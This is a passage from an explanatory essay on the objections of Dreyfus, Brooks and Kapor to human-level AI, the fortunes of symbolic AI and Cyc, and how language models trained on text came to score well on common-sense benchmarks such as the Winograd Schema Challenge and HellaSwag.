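# Embodiment, common sense and tacit knowledge: objections to human-level AI around 2000, and how they fared

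## What did the critics say machines lacked?

Human-level AI means a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can do, whether or not it can do physical work. Around 2000, a few prominent technologists forecast such machines within decades. Critics replied that the forecasts left out most of what makes people intelligent: a body, practical skill, and an understanding of everyday life so familiar that nobody can write it all down. The best-known critics were the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. They agreed on little else, and Brooks was trying to build intelligent machines himself.

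### The forecasts and the people who doubted them

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029, according to the publisher's note in his later book *The Singularity is Nearer*. He expected to achieve it largely by copying the brain. In a March 1999 interview with The Christian Science Monitor, *'Human' machines*, he predicted that by 2029 people would be able to scan a brain, record every detail that matters to how it processes information, and re-create those processes in a computer.

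Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued from the price of hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s. He explained the arithmetic again in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He started with the retina, whose job scientists understand fairly well, and estimated that a vision program needs about a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. He then scaled that up by volume from the retina to the whole brain and got about 100 trillion operations a second, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030. His earlier estimate, based on counting neurons, was ten times lower. But a tenfold error shifts the date by only about five years if prices fall a hundredfold every decade, the rate Moravec had charted for transistors in 1974.

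Brooks accepted the forecast that computers would match the brain's raw power within a couple of decades, Kurzweil (2002) reported in *Review of Flesh and Machines*. But Brooks objected that Kurzweil had not explained where the software would come from and had neglected the body. Kurzweil replied that the software would come from studying how the brain works, and that engineers could give a machine a body, or a virtual body in a virtual world.

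Dreyfus had been attacking AI for much longer than the others. According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), when Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s, students told him that the computer had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. The research organisation RAND then hired him to assess its AI work, and released his pessimistic report over the objections of the researchers he had criticised. He published a book in 1972 and a revised edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, in 1992. He drew his arguments from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, philosophers who start from how people experience the world while acting in it. In *On the Internet* (2001) he criticised Moravec and Kurzweil, among others, though the review *The network company and its reality romantics* objected that he had treated a marginal group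 as representative of the whole internet.

Brooks worked inside the field that Dreyfus attacked. Salon's *Flesh, robots and God* (2002) introduced him as the director of MIT's 230-person Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the founder of a robotics company. Although he objected to the field's method, Brooks argued in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that nothing in principle prevents an intelligent machine of silicon and steel, because people are themselves machines, made of molecules that interact by rules.

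Kapor, who came from the software business, entered the dispute by betting Kurzweil that no computer would pass for a person in typed conversation by 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) describes the bet. Kapor gave his reasons in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), where he said he disagreed only with the minority of AI researchers who took an extreme position.

### The ideas in dispute

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI research was symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit symbols and hand-written rules. In Brey's account, an intelligent system takes in information, processes it and produces a response. To process information, the system must first represent it, and symbolic AI does this with symbols whose shapes, like those of words, have nothing to do with what they stand for. Rules determine what the program does with each symbol based only on its shape, so a program can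 process the symbol for "dog" correctly without any grasp of what a dog is. If everything a person knows could be put into such symbols and rules, a computer could reproduce the person's intelligent behaviour.

Nobody writes the rules for a neural network. In the usual method of the 1990s, a designer supplied examples of inputs with their correct outputs, and the program adjusted a large number of numerical weights, which stored what it learned, until its outputs were correct. By 2001, Brey reported, such networks could recognise faces and read text aloud, but they could not handle mathematical or logical problems. A large language model (LLM) is a much later kind of neural network, which developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Nobody in the dispute was considering LLMs. The closest idea was a proposal, which Kapor attributed to Kurzweil,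 to let a machine acquire its knowledge from scanned books.

Common sense, in this debate, is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations that adults take for granted. Dreyfus borrowed an example from Douglas Lenat, a symbolic AI researcher who was trying to put millions of such facts into a computer: when President George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is in Washington too. Anyone could state this fact, but nobody would bother to. Tacit knowledge is what people know or can do without being able to state it fully, such as how to ride a bicycle. The two overlap, but the fact about Bush's foot is common sense that isn't tacit, and a chess grandmaster's ability to judge a position is tacit knowledge that most adults lack.

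Dreyfus used "the background" to mean the shared practices and sense of relevance that lie behind facts and rules and give them meaning. His example is walking into a familiar sort of room. People know that rooms have floors and walls, but they don't consult that knowledge. They ignore the dust unless they are janitors, and they pay no attention to whether the window is open unless it is hot. A modern visitor to a seventeenth-century nobleman's drawing room could have a complete list of what such rooms contain and still not know what to attend to or how to behave.

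Brooks used "embodiment" to mean having a body whose actions change what it senses. Situatedness means responding directly to one's immediate surroundings rather than to an abstract description of them. Dreyfus quotes the AI researcher David Chapman describing a situated program that keeps a record only of the cup it is drinking from, whichever cup that is, and has no general inventory of cups. Chapman and his colleague Philip Agre tried out such ideas in programs that played computer games, so a program can be situated, in a small way, without a physical body.

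### Five separate claims

The critics drew at least five claims from these ideas. The claims are easy to confuse, but it helps to separate them because a single machine could disprove one without disproving the others.

Dreyfus is best known for claiming that nobody can write common sense down as facts and rules. To use a stored fact, a program has to work out that the fact is relevant, and any rules it consults to do this add to what it has to search. Retrieval should therefore get harder the more facts a program stores, whereas a person who knows a situation well finds the relevant things more easily. Brooks, writing about the 1972 book, read Dreyfus as saying that machines could not have such abilities in principle, and called that his mistake. But in the 1992 edition Dreyfus concedes that no one has proved symbolic AI impossible, and says that making the background explicit seemed to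 him "a hopeless task". This is a very confident claim about what can be done in practice, and it concerns only knowledge in the form of symbols and rules.

According to Brey, Dreyfus was at first fairly optimistic about expert systems, programs that apply rules that engineers have gathered from specialists, because a narrow speciality seemed to need little common sense. He changed his mind after he and his brother Stuart studied how people acquire skills. They concluded that beginners follow rules, while experts simply see what to do. Dreyfus wrote that insisting experts still follow the old rules unconsciously is like insisting that cyclists ride on invisible training wheels. In his lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (1998), he argued that an engineer who asks an expert for rules forces the expert back to a beginner's level, and ends up with a beginner's program. He made an exception for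 completely formal domains, such as parts of mathematics.

Kapor's claim was broader because it covers any machine that learns from text, whether or not it uses rules. He argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that book learning only adds to this. Most of what they learn from experience, especially about physical, perceptual and emotional life, is tacit and never written down. A judge would therefore still detect a machine that had read a whole library. Kapor bet only that this would remain true until 2029, but his essay also refers to what the computer "does not know and cannot know", which is a much stronger claim. If a learning program found in text what no one had managed to put into rules, Kapor would be wrong about books, but Dreyfus could still be right about rules.

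Dreyfus and Kapor both held that human concepts depend on having a human body. Brey found Dreyfus unclear on this point and considered two readings. The first is that intelligence extends through the whole body and cannot exist without it. Brey thought this implausible for abstract reasoning, since people who lose limbs or become paralysed can still think. The second is that intelligence needs a body to develop. Children first use numbers on things they can see and handle, and abstract thought may grow out of that. Brey thought Dreyfus leaned towards the second reading, and the end of Dreyfus's 1992 introduction fits it. Dreyfus allowed that a learning machine does not need everything spelled out, but he argued that it must share enough of people's concerns and structure to generalise as they do. He thought such a machine at least as unlikely as a symbolic program that captured our humanity.

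Brooks thought that complex behaviour comes from many simple processes running together, as in his walking robot Genghis, and that engineers should start with machines that cope with the physical world and work up to reasoning. An insect's body would be enough to begin with, so his view falls well short of the claim that concepts need a human body. Moravec, an optimist, also proposed developing robots from the bottom up. In an exchange about his 1998 paper, Hanson and Moravec (1998), he said that the founders of symbolic AI had made "a giant mistake" in copying only the conscious surface of thought.

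Brooks admitted that existing robots and simulations of living things fell well short of real organisms. The settings might be slightly wrong, the environments too simple, or the computers too slow. He doubted that any of these fully explained the shortfall, and bet instead that there was some mathematical idea about living systems that was in plain view but that nobody had yet noticed.

How to test each claim depends on how strong it is. A single working machine would refute the claim that human-level AI is impossible, but it would refute the claim that such AI is not coming soon only if it arrived early enough.

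| Claim | Who held it | How strongly | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can write common sense down as facts and rules | Dreyfus | Impractical ("hopeless"), though without a proof | A hand-written store of facts and rules that lets a program understand everyday situations about as well as a person does |
| Rules cannot capture expert skill | Dreyfus, with his brother Stuart | Impossible for rule-based programs outside formal domains, on Brey's account | A program that applies rules drawn from specialists and performs at their level in a field such as medicine |
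| Most human knowledge never reaches the written page | Kapor | Not by 2029, with some language that suggests never | A machine that learns from text alone and still holds up when a shrewd judge asks about physical and emotional experience |
| Human concepts need a human body | Dreyfus and Kapor | Very unlikely without one (Dreyfus); not by 2029 (Kapor) | A learner with no body that applies human concepts to new cases as people do |
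| Intelligence must be built up from robots | Brooks; Moravec in part | Impractical by other routes; no limit on machines as such | A machine with broad powers of reasoning and language that its makers did not develop from a robot |

Neural networks are hard to place in the table. A network that showed common sense would not refute Dreyfus's argument about rules, because he did not count networks as symbolic systems. In the 1980s he had welcomed their return as an answer to people who asked what else intelligence could be if not symbols. But if the network had no body, it would count against what he said about bodies. It would also count against his 1992 prediction that the revived approach was probably "merely getting its deserved chance to fail".

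## Why could common sense not be written down as rules?

Dreyfus built his best-known argument on a children's story. In a lecture at the University of Houston in January 1998, he began with earlier AI successes. In the late 1960s, MIT researchers wrote programs for "micro-worlds", small artificial settings in which the programmer has decided in advance what can matter. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, for instance, took commands and answered questions about blocks and pyramids on a screen. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, expected the field to reach its goal within a generation, and the obvious way forward was to make the micro-worlds bigger. But the programs failed when researchers tried stories that any four-year-old can follow.

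### The birthday story

In 1972 Eugene Charniak, one of Minsky's students, was working on a program to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, Penny and Janet go to the store to get presents for Jack's birthday. Janet decides to get a kite. Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has a kite, and adds, "He will make you take it back."

A program that relies on grammar will take "it" to mean the last kite mentioned, the one Jack already owns, and conclude that Jack will make Janet return his old kite. Children understand that "it" is the new kite, even though the story leaves out that the presents are for Jack, that Janet means the kite as a present, and that a boy with one kite doesn't want a second. Seymour Papert and his colleague Goldstein, whose analysis Dreyfus quotes at length, added that the reader has to know how shops work. In a society where people returned old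 goods and never new ones, "it" might well be the old kite.

Charniak's remedy was to give the program a store of knowledge about birthdays. Minsky's group called such a store a frame, meaning a data structure that lists what is typical of some object or situation. When the word "birthday" turns up, the program starts small routines that check the rest of the story for likely developments. Someone will need to buy a present, Jack may already have it, and the buyer may then have to return it. Dreyfus accepted that this fills in part of what the story leaves out.

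He thought it broke down at the fact that settles what "it" means, roughly that a person who has one of something doesn't want another just like it. In Houston he asked where a programmer would put this fact, since it isn't particularly about birthdays, household objects or gifts. It is also false, because people who have a dollar are glad of another, and the same goes for marbles and cookies. The programmer can list these as exceptions, but one cookie is plenty if it is three feet across, and a thousand marbles are more than most children can handle. These exceptions to the exceptions fail in turn for a cookie monster or a child who is mad about marbles.

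Papert and Goldstein answered that the frame supplies what is normal, and the writer has to mention anything unusual. Dreyfus replied that writers don't do this. If Janet had chosen marbles, no writer would have explained that a child can use more than one. Duplication is also only one reason to return a present. It might be the wrong size, run on the wrong voltage, make too much noise or seem too childish, and a program needs further facts to make sense of each of these reasons.

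### Why more facts would not help

So far this sounds like a problem of how many exceptions a computer can store, and Minsky had thought about it in those terms. Dreyfus gave Minsky's estimate of the facts required as about 100,000 in the Houston lecture and as 10 million in the 1992 edition. A modern computer can store even the larger number.

Dreyfus objected that every rule about everyday life holds only if everything else is equal. Before a program applies a rule, it has to establish that nothing makes the case unusual, and almost anything might. Brey illustrates the difficulty with the word "hot", which can mean "at a high temperature" or "peppery". A programmer can add a rule that selects the second meaning when the text is about spicy food. But someone writing about Mexican food may also want to warn that a dish has a high temperature, so the programmer needs another rule for when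 to apply the first one. This new rule can misfire in the same way.

The University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998) gives an example from horse racing. People judging a jockey's chances look at the jockey's past results and ignore the goldenrod growing beside the track, unless they know the jockey is allergic to it. Storing the fact about the allergy is easy, but it is hard to retrieve it only when it matters without also checking every other fact about the jockey, the track and the local plants for relevance. Dreyfus therefore expected that adding more facts would make the problem worse.

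A program could first work out what kind of situation it is in, and then consult only the facts stored for that kind of situation. Dreyfus had considered this in his 1979 introduction, which the 1992 edition reprints. Suppose there are well-dressed babies and people are presenting new toys, and the program has to decide whether this is a birthday party or a beauty contest. It has to pick out the features that matter, but which features matter depends on the kind of event. Dreyfus concluded that symbolic AI faced a dilemma. If programmers fix the relevant features in advance, they never finish adding qualifications. If they let the context determine the features, the program has to recognise the context before it has any features to recognise it by.

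Dreyfus's own explanation was that people have no such list and rely instead on know-how, which they acquire by growing up among other people. Someone reading about Jack can imagine being given a second kite and notice how that would feel. In the 1992 introduction, Dreyfus borrowed an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu, who studied a society where gift exchange matters a great deal. There, immediately giving back an identical object means refusing the gift. A good return gift has to be different and come later. How different and how much later are matters of style that members of the society handle easily. A person with enough of this skill can even invent a new kind of gift that everyone afterwards recognises as just right. Dreyfus argued that a database of facts about gifts would fail on a story about such an invention, because nothing in it would explain why the new gift counted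 as one.

### The frame problem

Researchers who used formal logic had run into a related difficulty called the frame problem, which is unrelated to Minsky's frames. Suppose a program represents the world as a set of logical sentences and has to work out what changes when Janet carries the kite to the till. The sentence that defines carrying gives the kite's new position, but not whether the kite is still red, whether marbles still cost the same or whether Jack is still a year older. People assume that these things stay the same. In ordinary logic that doesn't follow from the sentences given, so the programmer has to add others, called frame axioms, stating what each action leaves unchanged. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, there are 100,000 combinations to cover, and in nearly all of them the action doesn't affect the property.

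This is the narrow frame problem. Philosophers often use the name for a wider problem, which is how a person or program can tell which of the many things they know are relevant to a new event without checking them all. This wider problem is Dreyfus's problem of relevance. John McCarthy (1985), who had founded the logical approach to AI, proposed reserving the name for the narrow problem, which he considered essentially solved, and finding another name for the wider one.

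His solution was non-monotonic reasoning. In ordinary logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion. Everyday reasoning isn't like that, since one new fact can easily change a person's mind. Non-monotonic logics allow a program to draw a conclusion for the time being and withdraw it later. In the version that McCarthy called circumscription, the programmer writes an escape clause into each rule, and the program assumes that as few cases are abnormal as its information allows. For Jack, the rule might be:

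*has(person, kind) and not abnormal(person, kind) → does not want another(person, kind)*

If the program has no information that makes Jack and kites abnormal, it concludes that he doesn't want a second kite. If the programmer later adds that marbles are abnormal, the conclusion no longer follows for marbles, and the rule itself doesn't have to change. Giant cookies need a second escape clause inside the first. The same method handles the narrow frame problem. The program assumes by default that things stay as they are unless an action changes them, and this one default can replace most of those 100,000 combinations.

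This answers part of Dreyfus's argument. He had written as though a programmer needed the complete list of exceptions before a program could use the rule, but with a non-monotonic logic the list can stay unfinished. The logic doesn't supply the exceptions, though, so someone still has to enter the fact that marbles are abnormal. And if Jack collects kites, a rule about collectors will conflict with the rule about duplicates, and someone has to tell the program which rule takes priority.

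### McCarthy's reply to Dreyfus

McCarthy wrote one of the five reviews of Dreyfus's book that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 1996, together with a response. He regarded developing better logics for exceptions as a task for research, while Dreyfus saw a dead end. McCarthy had given his reasons in an earlier exchange with the Dreyfus brothers. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) agreed that the problem of common sense was unsolved, but pointed out that this did not prove it unsolvable. He had proposed giving programs common sense in 1958 and had always expected it to be difficult. "It's just a fact that science takes a long time," he wrote, and researchers had begun to formalise non-monotonic reasoning only in the late 1970s.

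McCarthy also questioned the brothers' alternative, which was that people see likeness directly, without comparing lists of features. He answered that people can observe very little of what their own brains do, so noticing no intermediate steps doesn't show that there are none. The brothers suggested that a child who plays with liquids for years might simply build up a collection of typical cases. McCarthy couldn't see how "typical" differed from the generality that a theory would need. His best example came from Sherlock Holmes, who knew that the dog had not barked and that the horse trainer was the dog's master, and inferred that the trainer had stolen the horse. Logic explains how a person can combine facts from separate sources like this. It is hard to see how people could do so with only a collection of separately learned skills, or why they would tell each other so much in plain statements.

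Papert had put the general complaint more bluntly in 1968. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* recounts that he accused Dreyfus of the "Unthinkable Fallacy", declaring a procedure impossible because one can't think how to carry it out. The charge also fits Dreyfus's 1979 argument that all intelligent behaviour rests on a sense of what we are that we can never explicitly know. It fits the 1992 introduction less well, where he claimed no proof and called symbolic AI a "degenerating research program", the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for work that begins with impressive results in a limited area and then stalls when researchers try to extend it.

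McCarthy and the later Dreyfus therefore disagreed more about where to put the effort than about what is possible. McCarthy's position on that question did not improve with time. In *Concepts of Logical AI* (2000), 42 years after he first proposed the programme, he still held that human-level AI based on logic would require extensions to the way researchers use logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, which lists book-length attempts from 1991 and 2006, still describes formalising commonsense reasoning as a "challenging problem".

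### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that nobody had tried hard enough. He liked to tell a story from the 1980s about a program that diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles (Stanford Magazine, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, 2023). Lenat concluded that the program didn't have enough knowledge, whereas Dreyfus would have blamed the attempt to replace understanding with rules. In 1984 Lenat set out to supply that knowledge with Cyc, which began as a ten-year project at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium.

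Cyc was meant to hold facts like the one about George Bush's left foot. Lenat's team might collect everything that newspaper articles assume their readers already know about water, for example. They entered this knowledge as statements in logic, using categories general enough to serve any purpose. Lenat believed that a programmer who chose categories to suit one task would do well at first but then be unable to expand the program. The categories had to cover space, time, causes, beliefs and institutions, as well as recurring occasions such as restaurant dinners and birthday parties.

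Lenat understood the difficulty of language as well as Dreyfus did. One of his examples was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" means the dog, but if the second sentence were "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it", "it" would mean the window. Dreyfus thought this showed that readers imagine themselves in front of the shop window. Lenat planned to describe seeing, wanting and moving in enough detail for his system to reason about people doing these things.

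Lenat also knew that searches slow down as a store of facts grows. He proposed to wait until this happened, find out what extra knowledge people use to narrow the search, and enter that as well. Dreyfus thought this would only give the system more to search. According to the University of Houston presentation, Lenat's attempt to write explicit rules of relevance failed after more than 1,000 of them. The presentation consists of notes from a class on Dreyfus's ideas, though, and doesn't explain what counted as failure.

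Lenat expected that once his team had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would learn by reading and by running its own experiments. In 1986 he estimated that it would need at least 250,000 rules. A few years later, in a public television series about computers, he gave the project a 60 percent chance of success. Dreyfus appeared in the same programme to argue against him and, by his own account, came across as ill-informed. He used the 1992 introduction to make his case properly, and predicted there that the dream of symbolic AI would very probably be over by the end of the century.

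By 1995 the team had gone well past the 1986 estimate. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reported about a million hand-made axioms covering roughly 100,000 concepts, after a person-century of work. Cyc had by then moved to its own company, Cycorp. In 2001 Brey found the company marketing it for searching databases and improving translation and speech recognition. Nobody still expected it to solve machine translation, which a system with human common sense should have been able to do. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that its developers were again describing it as ready for use. It could work out that Isaac Newton is no longer alive, that an apple falls if you let go of it, and that an apple is not bigger than a person. Few reference books contain that last fact, so the team had captured some real common sense. But these examples show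 Cyc answering questions about stored knowledge, which Dreyfus had never denied a database could do. He doubted that it could find the right fact while following a story.

Lenat died on August 31, 2023, aged 72. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he admitted that he had never managed to use it himself. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a harsher essay by the writer Yuxi Liu, who estimated that Cyc had taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million to amass about 30 million assertions, and concluded that it had failed. The breakthrough that Lenat had repeatedly predicted never came.

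These totals allow a rough check on the promise that Cyc would learn for itself. The team had produced about 10,000 axioms per person-year of work by 1995, and about 15,000 assertions per person-year over the whole life of the project. The two counts may not cover quite the same things, but the second should have been many times the first if Cyc had ever begun to read and learn on its own.

Cyc was the most determined attempt to do what Dreyfus called hopeless, and it fell short of the test Lenat himself had set, which was to learn from books. Dreyfus was right about the outcome, though people gave up later than he forecast. The failure is weaker evidence for his explanation. Cyc might have stalled because it couldn't find the relevant facts, as he predicted, but it might also have stalled because entering knowledge by hand is slow, or because the team never got it to read English well enough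 to take over the job.

### What the argument leaves open

In 1979 Dreyfus conceded that there might be no way to prove that the background can't be represented, because any fact he cited in support would be one that someone could represent. Lenat's staff could easily have entered the giant cookie and the child who is mad about marbles. But the birthday story does show that a list of such facts has no natural end, and that making it longer doesn't solve the problem of choosing which entry to use. This is a serious objection to hand-written rules, and neither McCarthy's logics nor Cyc overcame it.

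The regress can't be an objection to every mechanism, because people understand the story and their brains are finite. The University of Houston presentation includes a version from Ludwig Wittgenstein that makes this clear. Suppose I recognise plants by a rule that mentions leaves and bark. I then need rules for recognising leaves and bark, and further rules for whatever those mention. Since I can recognise plants, I must eventually reach something that I recognise without a rule. But then I may recognise plants without one too. The argument doesn't prove that I do, and McCarthy's warning about introspection also applies here, but it gives a reason to look for a process that stops the regress. Dreyfus proposed practice. In the Houston lecture he described children who play with water until they have learned to handle something like 10,000 typical cases, without any theory of water.

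A computer can also learn from cases. The regress begins only when a programmer has to state, in terms of kites and presents, when a rule about kites and presents applies. Nobody has to state this for a neural network, whose rules for adjusting its weights do not mention kites or presents. Dreyfus had other reasons, concerning the body and its needs, to doubt that networks would generalise as people do. McCarthy had allowed in 1986 that AI might need processes besides logical inference, although he proposed to keep them under the control of logic.

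## How did models trained on text come to have common sense?

Computers eventually got their common sense from ordinary sentences that nobody had written for that purpose. During training, a language model predicts each word of a text (or, often, each piece of a word) from the words before it. The prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the model's vocabulary. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the word the writer actually used. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The procedure shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over billions of words.

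A network can greatly reduce its penalty by learning grammar and stock phrases. Many of the remaining errors concern what the text is about. For example, "sang", "melted" and "broke" are all grammatical ways to continue "Janet dropped the glass on the kitchen floor and it". A network whose weights reflect what happens to dropped glasses will give "broke" a much higher probability than the other two, and it will get lower penalties on thousands of similar sentences.

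A network can learn a regularity that writers never state. Cyc's staff had to enter by hand the fact that an apple is not bigger than a person. But in many books people hold apples, put them in their pockets and bite into them. A network that treated apples as larger than people would predict the next word badly in those passages.

The same process bears on Dreyfus's problem of relevance. A language model predicts the next word from the preceding text, and its weights determine how much each part of that text affects the prediction. It has no separate step for looking up facts and checking whether they apply. Training adjusts those weights too. In a report on a horse race, the word "goldenrod" should barely change the prediction of who wins unless the report has also mentioned that the jockey is allergic to it. If training succeeds, the network learns this dependence from text about plants,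 allergies and races.

Dreyfus anticipated part of this. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI*, an essay on his ideas and language models, quotes him as writing that neural networks seem to undermine the assumption that "one must have abstracted a theory of a domain" to behave intelligently in it. But the usual networks of his day learned from examples that people had labelled with the right answers, and there were hardly any such examples for common sense. Text gets around this shortage because a model can learn by predicting the next word, and the text already contains the right answer.

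### One sentence, with numbers

The standard example of a common-sense question about language is a pair of sentences:

*The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.*

*The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.*

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The sentences differ by only one word, and the grammar of each doesn't show which object "it" means.

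Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, showed how to get an answer from a model that only assigns probabilities to words. They replaced "it" with each candidate in turn and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the rest of the sentence. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each is the probability of a word given everything before it, and the last column is their product.

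| The sentence up to "because", and then | "is" | "too" | last word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the trophy … is too **big** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| the suitcase … is too **big** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| the trophy … is too **small** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| the suitcase … is too **small** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.050 |

With "big" as the last word, the trophy is more probable by ten to one, and with "small", the suitcase is more probable by 25 to one. All of the difference comes from the probability the model gives the last word, and that is where its common sense lies. In training, whenever a writer used "big" after "the trophy is too", a model that gave the word a probability of 0.02 would get a penalty of 3.9, compared with 1.6 for a model that gave it 0.20. Sentences about sofas and doorways, or feet and shoes, change the weights in the same direction.

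The calculation leaves out how likely the model is to write "the trophy" or "the suitcase" itself. Suppose that after "because" it gives "the suitcase" a probability of 0.06 and "the trophy" only 0.005, perhaps because the suitcase was mentioned last. Including these probabilities in the calculation gives 0.00024 for the suitcase and 0.00020 for the trophy, so the model now gets the first sentence wrong. Trinh and Le found such mistakes when they scored whole sentences, and scoring only the words after the candidate generally worked better.

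They also compared the two readings word by word to see which words most affected the models' choice. In 97 of the 133 questions they examined this way, the word that decides the right answer was one of the two most influential. This suggests the models were often responding to the right part of the sentence, but it doesn't explain why.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Such pairs are called Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. His 1972 thesis contained a sentence about city councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". "They" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with pairs like this. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount the test's later history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.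 Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the test.

Levesque wanted to rule out shortcuts to the answer. A sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic doesn't qualify, since pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racing car that passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast doesn't qualify either, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The sentences also come in pairs, so that a program that always chooses the last thing mentioned gets one right and the other wrong, and scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. People score about 92 percent or higher on most sets of schemas.

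Schemas were hard to write. Davis wrote most of them, at about three an hour, and the collection researchers usually use has only 273 sentences.

The only contest took place at an AI conference in 2016. For the first round, the organisers used 60 passages with an ambiguous pronoun, an easier kind of question that they had been collecting from books, newspapers and magazines. Six systems entered, and the best got 58 percent. Most of the others relied on stored knowledge, but their designers had put in only what the published examples needed, and they did no better than chance on new ones. The micro-worlds of the 1960s had failed in the same way when researchers tried to extend them.

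Kocijan and colleagues report that in 2019 a logic-based program by a researcher named Sharma solved 84.2 percent of a slightly larger set of schemas when people analysed the sentences and supplied the background knowledge. It solved fewer than half when an automatic parser analysed the sentences instead. The logic was good enough once someone had worked out what the sentence meant and which facts were relevant. This fits Dreyfus's objection, but it also fits the simpler explanation that programs of this type couldn't read English well enough.

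### From guessing to near-human scores

Before 2018, the best program got 52.8 percent on the 273 sentences. Trinh and Le reached 63.7 percent by combining 14 language models. The training text mattered a good deal. Without using the answers, they searched a huge collection of web pages for documents whose phrases overlapped most with the test questions. Most were stories with long chains of events and many pronouns. A single model trained on these documents scored 62.6 percent, slightly better than a combination of ten models trained on other text.

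Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7 percent in 2019. That November, Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1 percent with a language model that they had trained further on questions of the same type. In 2020 GPT-3 got 88.3 percent without that further training. In about three years the test had gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved, without anyone writing down the facts about everyday objects needed to answer its questions.

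Sakaguchi's group had expected this and built a harder test, WinoGrande. They paid people online to write about 44,000 sentences, then used a program to remove those that simple statistical classifiers could answer, which left 12,282. People scored 94 percent. The group's model scored 79.1 percent at first, and by 2021 another team had reached 91.3 percent.

In HellaSwag, a common-sense test from 2019, a model reads a short scenario and picks the most plausible of four endings (*Equity with Efficiency*, 2026), rather than working out what a pronoun refers to. Its builders generated false endings by machine and kept the ones that fooled other models. People chose correctly more than 95 percent of the time, while the best models of 2019 scored less than 48 percent. In 2023, OpenAI reported a score of 95.3 percent for GPT-4.

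### Did the models find a shortcut?

In February 2011, when the test was only months old, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find clever brute-force methods for this one kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. He made the prediction in an email to Davis, which Kocijan and colleagues print. When Trinh and Le published their method, a commentary titled *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018) argued that data-driven approaches could not be serious models of the reasoning that language requires.

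Kocijan and colleagues concluded that Hofstadter had been right. They had assumed that a program would need common sense to work out what the pronouns referred to, because people seem to use it for that, but they later decided this was a mistake. The objection covers several complaints, some stronger than others.

One complaint is that a program can find the answers through simple word associations. Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that this was true of 37 of the 273 sentences. In one of these, a tree has crashed through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs but rarely about repairing trees. But these sentences are too few to explain the later scores. A program that got all 37 right and guessed at the other 236 would score about 57 percent. A program that scored 90.1 percent must have got at least 209 of those 236 right, or 89 percent.

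Researchers have also criticised the scoring. A program that always answers "the trophy" gets half the trophy sentences right without distinguishing big from small, so a score for single sentences overstates how often a model gets both sentences in a pair right. Elazar and colleagues (2021) changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring to remove such advantages, and the performance of existing language models dropped significantly. This is the best evidence that the early successes came partly from these advantages rather than from common sense. But Kocijan and colleagues note that it concerns models that had received extra training on questions with answers. It doesn't cover models like GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text.

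GPT-3 is open to a different objection, that it may have memorised the answers. It was trained on web text, and the schemas were on the web from early on, with the trophy sentence appearing in hundreds of articles. One group of language tests used unpublished schemas for scoring. Models reached 89 percent on these in 2019, against 96.1 percent for people. Those models could not have memorised the items, but they had received extra training on similar ones. Each objection can therefore be answered with results from one model or another, but no single result from those years answers them all.

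The larger tests also have faults. Kocijan and colleagues found WinoGrande sentences that contain their own answers. One says that square tablecloths won't cover round tables, then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square". More than half of the filtered sentences had also lost their partners, so they lacked the protection that pairing gives. HellaSwag never had that protection. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Chizhov and colleagues found in 2025 that many of its endings are ungrammatical or misleading, and that models often choose the same ending even when the scenario before it is irrelevant. A model may therefore earn much of a high score by spotting which ending looks human-written. Chizhov's group kept a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag.

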